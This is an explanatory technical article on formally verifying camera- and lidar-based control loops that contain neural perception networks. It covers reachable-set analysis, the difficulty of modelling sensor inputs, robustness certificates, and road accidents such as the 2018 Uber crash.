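# Verifying learned perception in closed-loop control

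## How a camera-based control loop works and what a safety proof of it says

A camera-based control loop steers, brakes or flies a vehicle according to what a camera records. The camera takes an image, a neural network turns the image into a few numbers, such as the distance to an obstacle, and a controller turns those numbers into a command. The vehicle moves, which changes the next image, and the cycle repeats, in some systems twenty times a second. Adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assistants and an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways all work this way. Some vehicles use a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, instead of a camera.

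Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually carried out by software, to establish that a model of a system has a stated property. Engineers have applied it to conventional control systems for decades. A loop that contains a neural network is harder to verify, because the network learned its behaviour from example images and nobody has specified what it should output for every possible image. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write that perception makes verification extremely difficult, because a network can have billions of parameters and its input images depend in complicated ways on the vehicle's position and on surroundings that are hard to model precisely.

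### One step of the loop

Mitra and colleagues divide such a system into four parts: a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the vehicle's dynamics, meaning the laws by which it moves. What links them is the state, written s, the few numbers that describe the vehicle, such as its distance from the centreline and its heading. One step of the loop is then

s′ = f(s, C(P(h(s, ξ))))

and the formula reads from the inside outwards. The sensor h produces an image from the state s and from ξ (the Greek letter xi), which stands for the environment factors: everything other than the state that changes the image, such as light, weather, worn markings or dirt on the lens. The perception network P turns the image into an estimate of the state. The controller C turns the estimate into a command, for instance a steering angle. The dynamics f combine the command with the actual state and give s′,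 the state one step later. Then s′ takes the place of s and the cycle begins again, which is why engineers call the loop closed.

The state s appears twice in the formula. The vehicle moves from its true state (the ground truth), but the controller has only an estimate of that state, so any error in the estimate affects the vehicle's motion and then the next image. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) write the same step as x′ = D(x, C(P(x, e))) in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, where P is the camera and C covers everything from image to command.

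### Aircraft taxiing and emergency braking

Much of the research on this problem uses the same two test cases. In the first, an aircraft rolls down a runway at 5 metres per second and should stay near the middle. Its state has two components: the crosstrack position p, which is the sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the direction of the runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, write the dynamics as

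p′ = p + vΔt sin θ  and  θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

where v is the speed, Δt the time step, L the distance between front and back wheels (5 metres) and φ the steering angle. The controller is a single line,

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

with the network's estimates standing in for p and θ. Katz and colleagues give no units for this law. Metres for p and degrees for both angles is the reading that fits: in radians, an aircraft 10 metres off the line would need a steering angle of more than a full turn.

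The literature uses similar names for two very different perception networks in this example. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes Boeing's own network, TaxiNet, which estimates both quantities from a camera on the right wing and passes them to a handwritten controller. It has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360×200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers per image, according to Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. The small research version comes from Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. They cropped simulated runway images, reduced them to 8×16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers, and trained a network with only 32 hidden units on the result. They kept the network small partly because that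 makes it quicker to verify, but a proof about it does not apply to Boeing's network.

The second test case is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and has to stop in time. The state is the distance d to the obstacle and the car's speed v. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) sets out the full model. A front camera in the driving simulator CARLA supplies frames of 32×32 pixels, and a perception network estimates the distance from each frame. A second network, trained by trial and error in simulation, receives that estimate and the true speed and outputs a braking command u between 0 and 1. Every 0.05 seconds, the distance falls by 0.05v and the speed by 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u). Full braking therefore gives a deceleration of 7.93 metres per second squared. At that rate a car travelling at 30 metres per second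 needs roughly 57 metres to stop, so some starting states end in a collision however good the perception is.

| | Aircraft taxiing (research version) | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| State | crosstrack position p, heading error θ | distance d, speed v |
| Image | 8×16, grey | 32×32, grey or colour |
| New command | once a second | 20 times a second |
| Starting states | p from −10 to 10 m, θ from −10° to 10° | d from 0 to 60 m, v from 0 to 30 m/s |
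| Unsafe states | more than 10 m from the centreline | distance zero before the car has stopped |
| Grid used in the analysis | 128×128 cells | 100×100 cells |

### What the proof claims

A closed-loop safety proof shows that the loop reaches no unsafe state from any starting state in a given set, whatever allowed values the environment factors take at each step. The usual formulation uses the reachable set, which contains every state the loop can be in at a given time. Let R₀ be the set of starting states and Ξ the set of allowed values of the environment factors. Then Rₖ₊₁ contains every state that one step of the loop can produce from some s in Rₖ with some ξ in Ξ. The loop is safe for K steps if none of the sets R₀ to R_K contains an unsafe state. Many specifications also require the loop to reach a goal, such as bringing the car to rest or returning the aircraft to the middle of the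 runway.

This definition lets the environment factors change freely from one step to the next. If Ξ includes both noon and dusk light, a proof must cover a sequence in which the light jumps from noon to dusk and back within a tenth of a second, as well as a real afternoon. This is pessimistic, but it means the proof covers the worst possible order of events, and order matters a great deal in a control loop.

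An accuracy score, unlike a safety proof, describes errors on single images. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that TaxiNet's estimates on 11,108 test images were off by 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees on average. These averages leave out the sign of the errors, the states at which they occur and whether they come one after another. The test images are also a fixed collection, whereas in operation the network's errors influence which images it receives next.

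Under the taxiing law, errors with the same average size can have very different effects. Suppose a network misjudges p by exactly 2 metres on every image and makes no other errors. Its mean absolute error on any test set is 2 metres. If the error changes sign from one image to the next, an aircraft that starts on the centreline stays within about 15 centimetres of it, because each wrong correction largely undoes the one before. If the sign is always the same, the aircraft settles 2 metres to one side. A constant heading error of 10 degrees moves the resting position by almost 6 metres, over half the way to the edge. By contrast, a single 2-metre error in p shifts the aircraft by less than 25 centimetres before the controller brings it back.

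In the braking example, the car loses stopping distance whenever the network overestimates the distance so badly that the car does not brake. At 20 metres per second, it loses about 70 centimetres in one such frame and nearly 13 metres in twenty consecutive frames, which last one second.

Julian and colleagues produced runs of this kind deliberately, using the small taxiing network with a rudder law of slightly different form. In 400 ordinary simulated runs, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. They then used a search algorithm to look for a sequence of slight image alterations that would take the aircraft off the taxiway, with a cap on the change to any one pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the search found no such sequence at a cap of 0.027, but at 0.028 it found one of 26 steps. At 0.040, eleven steps were enough, all pushing the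 network's output in the same direction. At 0.035, pushing in one direction was not enough, and the successful sequence turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. When they instead used the most effective of 5,000 random alterations at each step, also with a cap of 0.035, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the centreline, so random testing at that level would have missed the failure.

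That is the standard argument for proof over testing. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) argue that testing can expose failures but cannot rule them out, whereas verification can rule them out for a model of the system. Being limited to a model is a real disadvantage, since simulation and road tests can run on the full-scale vehicle.

### How software bounds a neural network

Because even a small range of states contains infinitely many inputs, verification software works with whole sets of inputs rather than testing each one. The simplest such set is a box, in which each input value lies between a lower and an upper limit. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes the most basic method, interval arithmetic. A network is a long chain of simple operations, and the limits on each operation's result are easy to calculate from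 the limits on its inputs. The software does this layer by layer until it has limits on the network's output.

The limits are always valid but often too wide. Suppose a toy network with one input x between 0 and 1 computes max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x). The first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the difference between 0 and 2. The difference is always exactly 1 because both terms grow together, but interval arithmetic ignores that dependence. Its limits therefore can't prove that the output is greater than zero. Splitting the input range in two solves the problem. The limits become 0.5 and 1.5 both for x between 0 and 0.5 and for x between 0.5 and 1, so the output is greater than zero over the whole range.

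This cutting is called branch and bound. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that the procedure ends either with a proof on every piece or with a counterexample, a concrete input that breaks the property. For larger networks, cutting inside the network is more efficient than cutting at the input. The common activation function ReLU, max(0, z), is zero for negative z and equals z for positive z, so the software treats the two cases separately, and the unit is linear in each. The number of cases can double with every unit. Deciding such questions for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case.

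Current tools combine this splitting with tighter limits that track how outputs depend on inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, works this way. The competition's scoring rules reflect what users want from a verifier. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

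### From bounds to a reachable set

Limits on a network's output cover only one decision, so Katz and colleagues divide the states into a grid to cover a whole journey. In the taxiing example, the grid covers positions from −11 to 11 metres and headings from −30 to 30 degrees. Each of its 16,384 cells spans about 17 centimetres and just under half a degree. For each cell, the software computes the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell can lead to, then uses them to compute the smallest and largest position and heading one step later.

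For the cell with p between 2.06 and 2.23 metres and θ between 0 and 0.47 degrees, the software might find that the steering angle lies between −2.5 and −1.0 degrees. With a time step of one second, the dynamics then put the next position between 2.06 and 2.27 metres and the next heading between −2.5 and −0.53 degrees. That rectangle overlaps ten cells of the grid, and the software treats all ten as reachable. It repeats the calculation from each of them, collects the cells reached and continues. If two consecutive steps give the same set of cells, every later step will too, so the result holds for all later times.

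The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the model can reach and possibly some it cannot. Cai and colleagues trace the extra states to two causes. Within a step, the calculation combines the most extreme heading in the cell with the most extreme steering angle, although the two may never occur in the same state. Between steps, it rounds the result outwards to whole cells and starts the next step from every state in them, so extra states from one step become input to the next. In their small illustrated example, the set fills nine cells after two steps, while the reachable states would fit into fewer than three.

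An over-approximation can add states to the exact set but not omit any, so if it contains no unsafe state, neither does the exact set. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a single network, whose real output meets the specification whenever the over-approximated output does. An analysis is sound if a verdict of "safe" guarantees that the model of the system cannot reach an unsafe state. Rounding in the computer can make an analysis unsound even if it is sound on paper. Akinwande and colleagues, who compute their bounds on graphics processors, do not claim soundness against floating-point error in the software library they use.

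When the over-approximation includes an unsafe state, the vehicle may still be unable to reach it, because the over-approximation can contain states that the vehicle never enters. Akinwande and colleagues therefore sort the cells of starting states into three groups. A cell is verified if the over-approximation meets the specification from every state in it. It is falsified if a simulation from any state in it produces an unsafe trajectory; the whole cell then counts as unsafe, even if other states in it are safe. All other cells are unresolved, though they may well be safe. Finer grids, further splitting and longer computation can resolve more cells, but the computation needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions. Two state variables are manageable, but halving the range of each of the 128 pixels in even the small taxiing image would give 2¹²⁸ cells, a 39-digit number.

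So the grid has to cover states, and the software has to work out which images can occur in each cell. To do that, it needs all four functions of the loop in a form it can compute with. The dynamics f are two lines of trigonometry, the controller C is a formula or a modest network, and the perception network P, however large, has known weights. But nobody has such a description of the sensor h for a real camera viewing real scenery.

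## Why there is no formal description of a valid camera or lidar input

A proof needs to know which images the sensor h can produce. At a state s, they form the set

I(s) = { h(s, ξ) : ξ ∈ Ξ },

with one image for every allowed combination of environment factors. If an engineer could write this set down, the software could bound the network's estimates for each grid cell. But ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, write that no established method exists for modelling the range of real-world images mathematically. There are separate reasons for this. Nobody can define a scene in terms of pixels, images have far more dimensions than states, and nobody knows everything that belongs in Ξ.

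### Runway images have no definition in pixels

One line is enough to specify a range of positions, such as −10 ≤ p ≤ 10 metres. Katz and colleagues point out that an equivalent specification for the taxiing camera would have to define every arrangement of pixel values that looks like a runway.

Verification software handles boxes well, but a box, which gives each pixel its own range of values, can contain many invalid images along with the valid ones. Suppose a toy camera has a single row of 16 pixels, and the centreline appears as one bright pixel on a dark background. The bright pixel moves as the aircraft moves sideways, so there are 16 valid images. Every pixel is bright in one of them and dark in the others, so a box that contains all 16 must let every pixel take any value from dark to bright. The box then also contains a row with no line, a row with five lines and random noise. Of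 its 65,536 purely black-and-white rows, only 16 are valid. No network can give a meaningful position for a row without a line, so a proof over the whole box fails even if the network is right about every image the camera can produce.

A better rule for the toy camera is that exactly one pixel is bright. Images of real tarmac break rules like this because paint wears off, skid marks cross the line, wet surfaces reflect the sky, and between two dashes there may be no line in view. Each exception needs another clause, and each clause may admit pictures that are not of runways. A complete definition of I(s) for every s would itself be a perception algorithm, since one could find the aircraft's position by searching for the state whose set contains the image. Engineers train networks on examples because they don't know how to write such an algorithm by hand.

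### Images have too many dimensions for a grid

The taxiing grid has 16,384 cells because it divides each of two variables into 128 intervals. Dividing each of the 128 pixels in the small taxiing image the same way gives 128¹²⁸ cells, about 5 × 10²⁶⁹. A computer that had checked a billion billion cells every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10³⁶. For the 216,000 numbers in a full-size TaxiNet image, the cell count has more than 450,000 digits.

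These figures rule out a grid over pixels, but high dimension alone does not make verification impossible. The latest version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) acknowledges that formal methods handle very large inputs in digital circuits, although circuit inputs are Boolean and perception inputs are partly continuous. Verification software can also pass a whole set of images, defined by a range for each pixel, through a network without subdividing those ranges.

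The images that matter also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. In the toy camera, one number, the position of the line, fixes all 16 pixels. If the state and a handful of environment factors fixed every pixel of a real image, the software could divide up those few quantities instead of the pixel values. But that requires a formula for h, so solving the dimension problem depends on first describing the sensor.

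### One state produces many images

Even in a flight simulator, p and θ do not determine what the camera on a taxiing aircraft records. Katz and colleagues collected their images along a 200-metre stretch of one runway. If two aircraft have the same p and θ but are a few metres apart along that stretch, the centreline dashes appear in different places in their images. Distance along the runway changes the pixels, but the state omits it because it does not affect whether the aircraft stays near the middle. Outdoors, the image also depends on cloud, rain, shadows, tyre marks, snow, insects on the lens and the ageing of the camera.

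Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry contrast this with the traditional successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control hardware. A driver's surroundings can affect it only through a well-defined interface that engineers designed, so they can list every possible input. But for an autonomous car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the relevant variables.

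*Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) distinguishes unknown parameters, unknown behaviours, and unknown agents or objects. The height of the sun is a parameter, and an engineer can give it a range from the horizon to directly overhead. What a pedestrian will do next is a behaviour, which is harder to bound. An object that nobody thought of has no variable in the model, so an engineer cannot give it a range.

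Engineers can over-approximate surroundings that they do not know in detail, but *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* warns that for autonomous systems this tends to produce so many false alarms that the analysis becomes useless. For example, if Ξ allows dirt anywhere on the lens, it allows a completely covered lens. The image is then black at every state, so no network can tell the left edge of the runway from the right, and the analysis has to report a possible failure. If Ξ instead limits the dirt to 5 per cent of the lens, a proof may succeed, but it does not apply to a lens with 6 per cent. Somebody also has to justify the limit by observation, because it is a claim about the world.

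A probabilistic model can treat a filthy lens as rare instead of either allowing or forbidding it. But the probabilities come from data, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry stress that they are only estimates, so the model must also represent their uncertainty.

### Lidar: simpler geometry, the same open environment

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and measures the time t until the reflection returns. The distance is ct/2, where c is the speed of light, so a pulse reflected by an object 20 metres away returns after about 133 nanoseconds. In the ideal case, each reading depends only on the distance to the first surface in the beam's direction, not on that surface's colour or shading. If a car drives parallel to a straight wall at distance w, a beam at an angle β from the perpendicular measures w / cos β. With the wall 2 metres away, the beam at 60 degrees measures 4 metres.

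A few formulas of this kind describe an entire corridor. Mitra and colleagues report closed-loop safety proofs for systems with such low-dimensional readings, including simulated racing cars with lidar, but only when there is no sensor noise.

The formula assumes that every pulse hits a surface and comes straight back. A window or a polished car door can deflect the pulse, so that it never returns or takes a longer path and makes the measured distance too large. Very dark surfaces return little light. Raindrops and dust can reflect part of the pulse early and create a false obstacle, and dense spray can hide a real one. These effects depend on materials, moisture and angles as well as on the car's position. If each of 20 beams may fail to return, one state has 2²⁰ possible patterns of missing readings, more than a million.

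Mitra and colleagues describe one attempt to learn these effects from data. Researchers trained a classifier to predict where deflected rays would disturb a scan. The resulting guarantee is meaningful only if the learned noise resembles real noise. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* discusses cameras at length, but its latest version singles out lidar as a major technical challenge to model.

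### The right answer depends on the world behind the image

A specification of the perception network would have to say which outputs are correct as well as which images can occur. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, gives the standard form for a program: whenever the input x meets a condition A(x), the output y must meet a condition B(x, y). For a program that sorts numbers, A says that x is a list of numbers, and B says that y contains the same numbers in ascending order. Anyone can check both conditions from x and y alone. For TaxiNet, B might say that y is within half a metre of the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline when the camera took the picture, but that distance is not part of x.

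Two different scenes can produce the same image. To a single camera, an obstacle 1 metre high at 30 metres looks as large as one 2 metres high at 60 metres, and on a dark road there may be nothing else in the image to tell them apart. In the emergency-braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 25 metres to stop. An estimate of 60 metres is correct for the taller obstacle, but for the shorter one it could delay braking until a collision is unavoidable. Therefore, no condition on x and y alone can determine whether "60 metres" is a correct output.

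Object recognition is even harder to specify. According to Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, a classical specification for the perception part of an emergency brake would require a formal definition of every type of road user, which they consider extremely difficult if not impossible. In practice, engineers use labelled data instead of a definition, with people or simulators assigning the right answer to each image in a large but finite set. TaxiNet's test images, for example, define the correct output only for the images in that set. Engineers can state some requirements purely in terms of pixels, such as that small pixel changes should barely alter the estimate, but a network that returns the same position for every image would meet that requirement.

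Both papers recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* the requirement for the emergency brake is a single line,

G [ vehicle moving ⇒ dist(vehicle, object) > Δ ],

where G means "at all times" and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The line contains no pixels and no definition of a pedestrian. It also tolerates any perception error that leaves the distance intact, which is sensible, since many errors are harmless.

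This defines correct behaviour, but the proof must still connect the vehicle's state to an image and the image to a braking command. Seshia and colleagues therefore introduce a rendering function, which turns a description of the scene (other cars, pedestrians, the road) into pixels. A simulator contains such a function for the scenes it can draw. For real scenes, the function is again h, and they write that much work remains on it.

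### What "perception is the weakest link" claims

Mitra and colleagues contrast perception with the controller and the vehicle dynamics, which existing techniques can handle even when they are complex. One testable hypothesis is that perception is the weakest link because the controller and dynamics have mathematical models that a proof can use, while the sensor has none. A proof's assumptions about sensor readings would then be the ones most likely to fail on a real vehicle.

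| Part of the loop | What the proof can use | How to compare it with the real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Controller C | its formula or code | the vehicle runs the same code |
| Perception network P | its weights | the vehicle runs the same network |
| Dynamics f | equations of motion | drive the vehicle and measure how it moves |
| Sensor h | no accepted model for real scenes | take images, without a complete list of conditions to cover |

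The hypothesis is about the basis of a proof. It could be true even if the network were very accurate and perception errors did not cause most accidents. Perception is a weak link in this sense only because the network's input comes from the sensor.

The vehicle model is another possible weak point in the proof. The taxiing equations hold the speed constant and leave out wind, tyre slip and steering delay. In the braking example, full braking always produces the same deceleration. On a wet road that allowed only half as much, a car at 20 metres per second would need 50 metres to stop instead of 25, and a proof for the dry road would not apply, however good the car's perception. But friction is a single number in the equations, so an engineer can measure it under different conditions and have the proof cover the whole measured range, which nobody can do for "all images of a runway".

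The other possible obstacle is the amount of computation required. According to Mitra and colleagues, most realistic, state-of-the-art perception networks are too large to verify formally, whether or not anyone can describe their inputs. Computation can also prevent a proof for a small network, even with a perfect model of the camera. Controllers usually perform better when they issue commands more often, but ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues report that existing methods can then verify less of the state space as safe, because every extra step adds to the over-approximation.

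To narrow down why a proof fails, engineers can give the controller the exact state instead of the network's estimate. If the proof still fails, perception is not the only problem. Operating the vehicle in the real world after a successful proof is a harder test. If the vehicle reaches a state that the proof excluded, engineers can check whether it moved in a way the equations did not allow or received an image that the sensor model did not contain.

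### Perception failures on the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had recorded. The timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), begins 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour, or about 20 metres per second.

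| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
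| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system predicted each object's path from its class and previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object.

The car was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. The system then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. After that, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.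 The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

In the accident, the software made a series of related mistakes over more than four seconds, a kind of failure that an accuracy score doesn't measure. The accident also illustrates the specification problem, because the software had to assign a person with a bicycle to one of a few classes that nobody had formally defined.

The crash is less clear as support for the weakest-link hypothesis. The radar and the lidar both detected the woman in good time. The one-second delay and the rule that discarded her previous positions were ordinary design decisions, and engineers could have stated and checked requirements for both without any model of a sensor. Uber changed the rule after the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, rather than perception, as the probable cause, and it listed Uber's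 inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

Perception failures that last for several frames also occur in driving software other than Uber's. Seshia reports track tests in which a car running Apollo 3.5 turned right while a pedestrian target crossed its path. Analysis of the failures showed that the software had lost track of the pedestrian several times.

In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), performs in poor visibility. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The agency must complete this analysis, which covers 3.2 million vehicles, before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). The investigation was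 still under way on 2 July 2026, when the agency asked Tesla for more data (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, and quotes the agency's preliminary findings. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not warn the driver until immediately before the collision. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

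Any engineer listing environment factors would include the conditions in question, such as sun glare, fog and dust. The investigation focuses on whether the software can detect that its view has deteriorated and alert the driver in time. This ability also matters for a safety proof that assumes clear visibility. The proof protects the vehicle only while visibility is clear, and a vehicle that depends on cameras has to judge that largely from their images.

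## What can be proved about the perception network on its own

Software can prove facts about the perception network P without a description of the sensor h, because engineers have all of P's weights. The software usually starts from an image that a camera has already recorded and examines only the images close to it. The recorded image is a valid input by definition, so nobody has to specify what a runway looks like.

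### Small pixel changes around a recorded image

Let x₀ be the recorded image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

|P(x) − P(x₀)| ≤ δ for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

The estimate must move by at most δ as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. For a classifier, the class must stay the same. The allowed images form a box. Ordinary images store 256 brightness levels, so researchers often write ε as a fraction of 255, where 1/255 is a change of one level.

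Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, show how such a bound could feed a control proof. Suppose that each estimated quantity is always within η of its actual value, that the machine obeys linear equations and that the controller multiplies the estimate by a fixed matrix K. Then the set X of possible states develops as

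Xₖ₊₁ = (A + BK)Xₖ ⊕ (−BK)[−η, η] ⊕ EW,

where ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of another. The term with Xₖ gives the motion under perfect perception. The term with η adds every displacement that an estimation error can cause, and EW adds outside disturbances.

The analysis was tested on a model of an electric motor whose speed and current must both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. With both estimates starting at 0.45 and errors of up to 0.05, it proved three of four controllers safe for 15 steps. It could not prove the fourth safe, although that controller is also stable. For one of the three, the proof failed once the error bound reached 0.1. This is expected, because a starting estimate of 0.45 with an error of 0.1 allows an actual value of 0.55, which is already outside the safe range.

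The perception experiment used a different system, a four-layer network that read 28×28 images of handwritten digits and output a number near 0 for even digits and near 1 for odd ones. With ε = 0.01, the analysis bounded the change in output by about 0.1 on average over 100 images, and by 0.29 in the worst case. Wang and colleagues think the worst-case bound is so large mainly because of over-approximation. They ran the two experiments separately because they lacked a suitable example and a fast enough method to combine them.

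### What local robustness leaves out

The controller is affected by the whole difference between the estimate and the actual state s, which has two parts:

|P(x) − s| ≤ |P(x) − P(x₀)| + |P(x₀) − s|.

Local robustness limits only the first part of the error. Wang and colleagues assume that the second part is zero, meaning that the network is exact on an undisturbed image. TaxiNet's average crosstrack error is 1.185 metres, so a robustness bound of 0.1 metres would cover less than a tenth of it.

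Engineers can measure the second part for recorded images, because they know the ground truth. But the vehicle will receive new images, which may lie outside every box that the software has checked. The software could check each new image as it arrives, but in the braking example it would have 50 milliseconds to do so. A proof about the next few seconds must also cover images that the camera has not yet taken. Wang and colleagues discuss a bound for the entire input space, called global robustness. Computing such a bound is NP-hard, and they write that existing methods work only for small, simple networks.

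The box also has the wrong shape for most real-world changes to an image. In the toy camera, letting the line move by one pixel needs ε = 1, and that box contains every possible image. A shadow that darkens part of a runway from 0.6 to 0.3 needs ε = 0.3, which also admits enough noise to erase a faint centreline. Skid marks and raindrops change some pixels a lot, so a box with ε = 1/255 excludes them. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, also argue that a box large enough to cover shadows or changes of viewpoint ignores the constraints that link the pixels, so the bounds become too loose to prove anything.

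### Brightness, contrast and camera motion

Engineers can exclude most of these unwanted images by describing the change itself. Brightening the whole image by α changes every pixel from x₀ᵢ to x₀ᵢ + α, so one number determines the entire image, and the allowed images form a line instead of a box. Changing the contrast multiplies every pixel by the same factor. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a single number can describe its strength too.

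Camera motion is harder to describe because it moves the contents of the image from one pixel to another. Durand and colleagues solve this for flat surfaces such as runways and traffic signs. For two views of a flat surface, a formula called a homography gives, for each pixel in the new image, the point in the original from which it takes its brightness. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, their formula for the horizontal position of that point simplifies to

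u₀ = x_c + f tan(α + ψ),

where x_c is the middle of the image, f is the focal length in pixels and α is now the pixel's horizontal angle from the centre of view. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turn of one degree shifts the middle of the image by about 17 pixels. During the turn, a single pixel might change from dark tarmac to white paint and back.

The software encloses this brightness curve between straight segments. It fits the segments to the brightness at sampled angles, so the curve may cross them between samples. From a limit on how fast the brightness can change (a Lipschitz constant), the software calculates how far past the segments the curve could go, and moves them outwards by that amount. The resulting bounds are sound, and a standard verifier can use them.

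Durand and colleagues tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16 per cent of the test images for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres, and 1 per cent for rotations of up to one degree. An aircraft on approach covers 10 centimetres in a few milliseconds. The developers had not trained this classifier for robustness, and doing so might raise these figures.

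The network may still work correctly on an image without a certificate, because the limits for individual pixels also allow images that no camera position would produce, and 178 of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time. The certificates assume a flat scene with nothing in front of it and a lens with known distortion.

One method for scenes that are not flat uses a dense three-dimensional scan of a room. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of test problems based on this method in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The images are 32×56 pixels, and the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and taking 20 images per second moves a metre between images, about 100,000 times as far.

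| Task | Allowed change | Images certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten object classes, 32×32 pixels | every pixel by up to 2/255 | 66% | Ladner and colleagues |
| Ten object classes, 32×32 pixels | every pixel by up to 8/255 | 35% | Ladner and colleagues |
| 200 object classes, 64×64 pixels | every pixel by up to 1/255 | 28% | Ladner and colleagues |
| Ten object classes, 32×32 pixels | sideways turn of up to 5° | 7% | Durand and colleagues |
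| Traffic signs | turns of up to 5° or shifts of up to 1 m | 0% | Durand and colleagues |
| Runway visibility | shift of up to 10 cm | 16% | Durand and colleagues |
| Runway visibility | rotation of up to 1° | 1% | Durand and colleagues |

The figures for pixel changes come from networks trained to be easy to certify, and such training can reduce accuracy. The network for changes of 2/255 classifies 84 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 57 per cent for the 8/255 network.

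### Boxes around objects and points on a runway

An object detector outputs a rectangular box around each object it finds. The standard measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 means the boxes coincide. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) requires an IoU of at least 0.5 for every allowed change to the image.

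Suppose the true box extends from 0 to 10 in both directions, and a verifier has shown that each edge of the predicted box is off by at most 1. Interval arithmetic finds that the shared area is at least 64 and the total area at most 180, so it guarantees an IoU of only 0.36. However, these two extremes can't occur together. Cohen and colleagues show that IoU rises whenever an edge moves towards its true position, so the worst case must be one of the 16 boxes with all four edges at their limits. The lowest IoU among these is 0.64, so the detector passes.

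They applied the method to 40 synthetic images of the approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather. The images have 256×256 pixels, and the network's layer sizes imply about 17 million weights. Noise could change each pixel by up to 0.002, or about half a brightness level on the usual 0–255 scale, and brightness could change by up to 0.02 over the whole image. The analysis assumes that the runway does not move within the image, so it does not cover camera motion.

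VNN-COMP includes a detector based on YOLOv2, with a much smaller core network and 52×52-pixel images. Its specification requires at least one box to identify the same object with enough confidence. A proof would show that the detector still detects the object, but the box could be the wrong size, and the detector could also report objects that don't exist.

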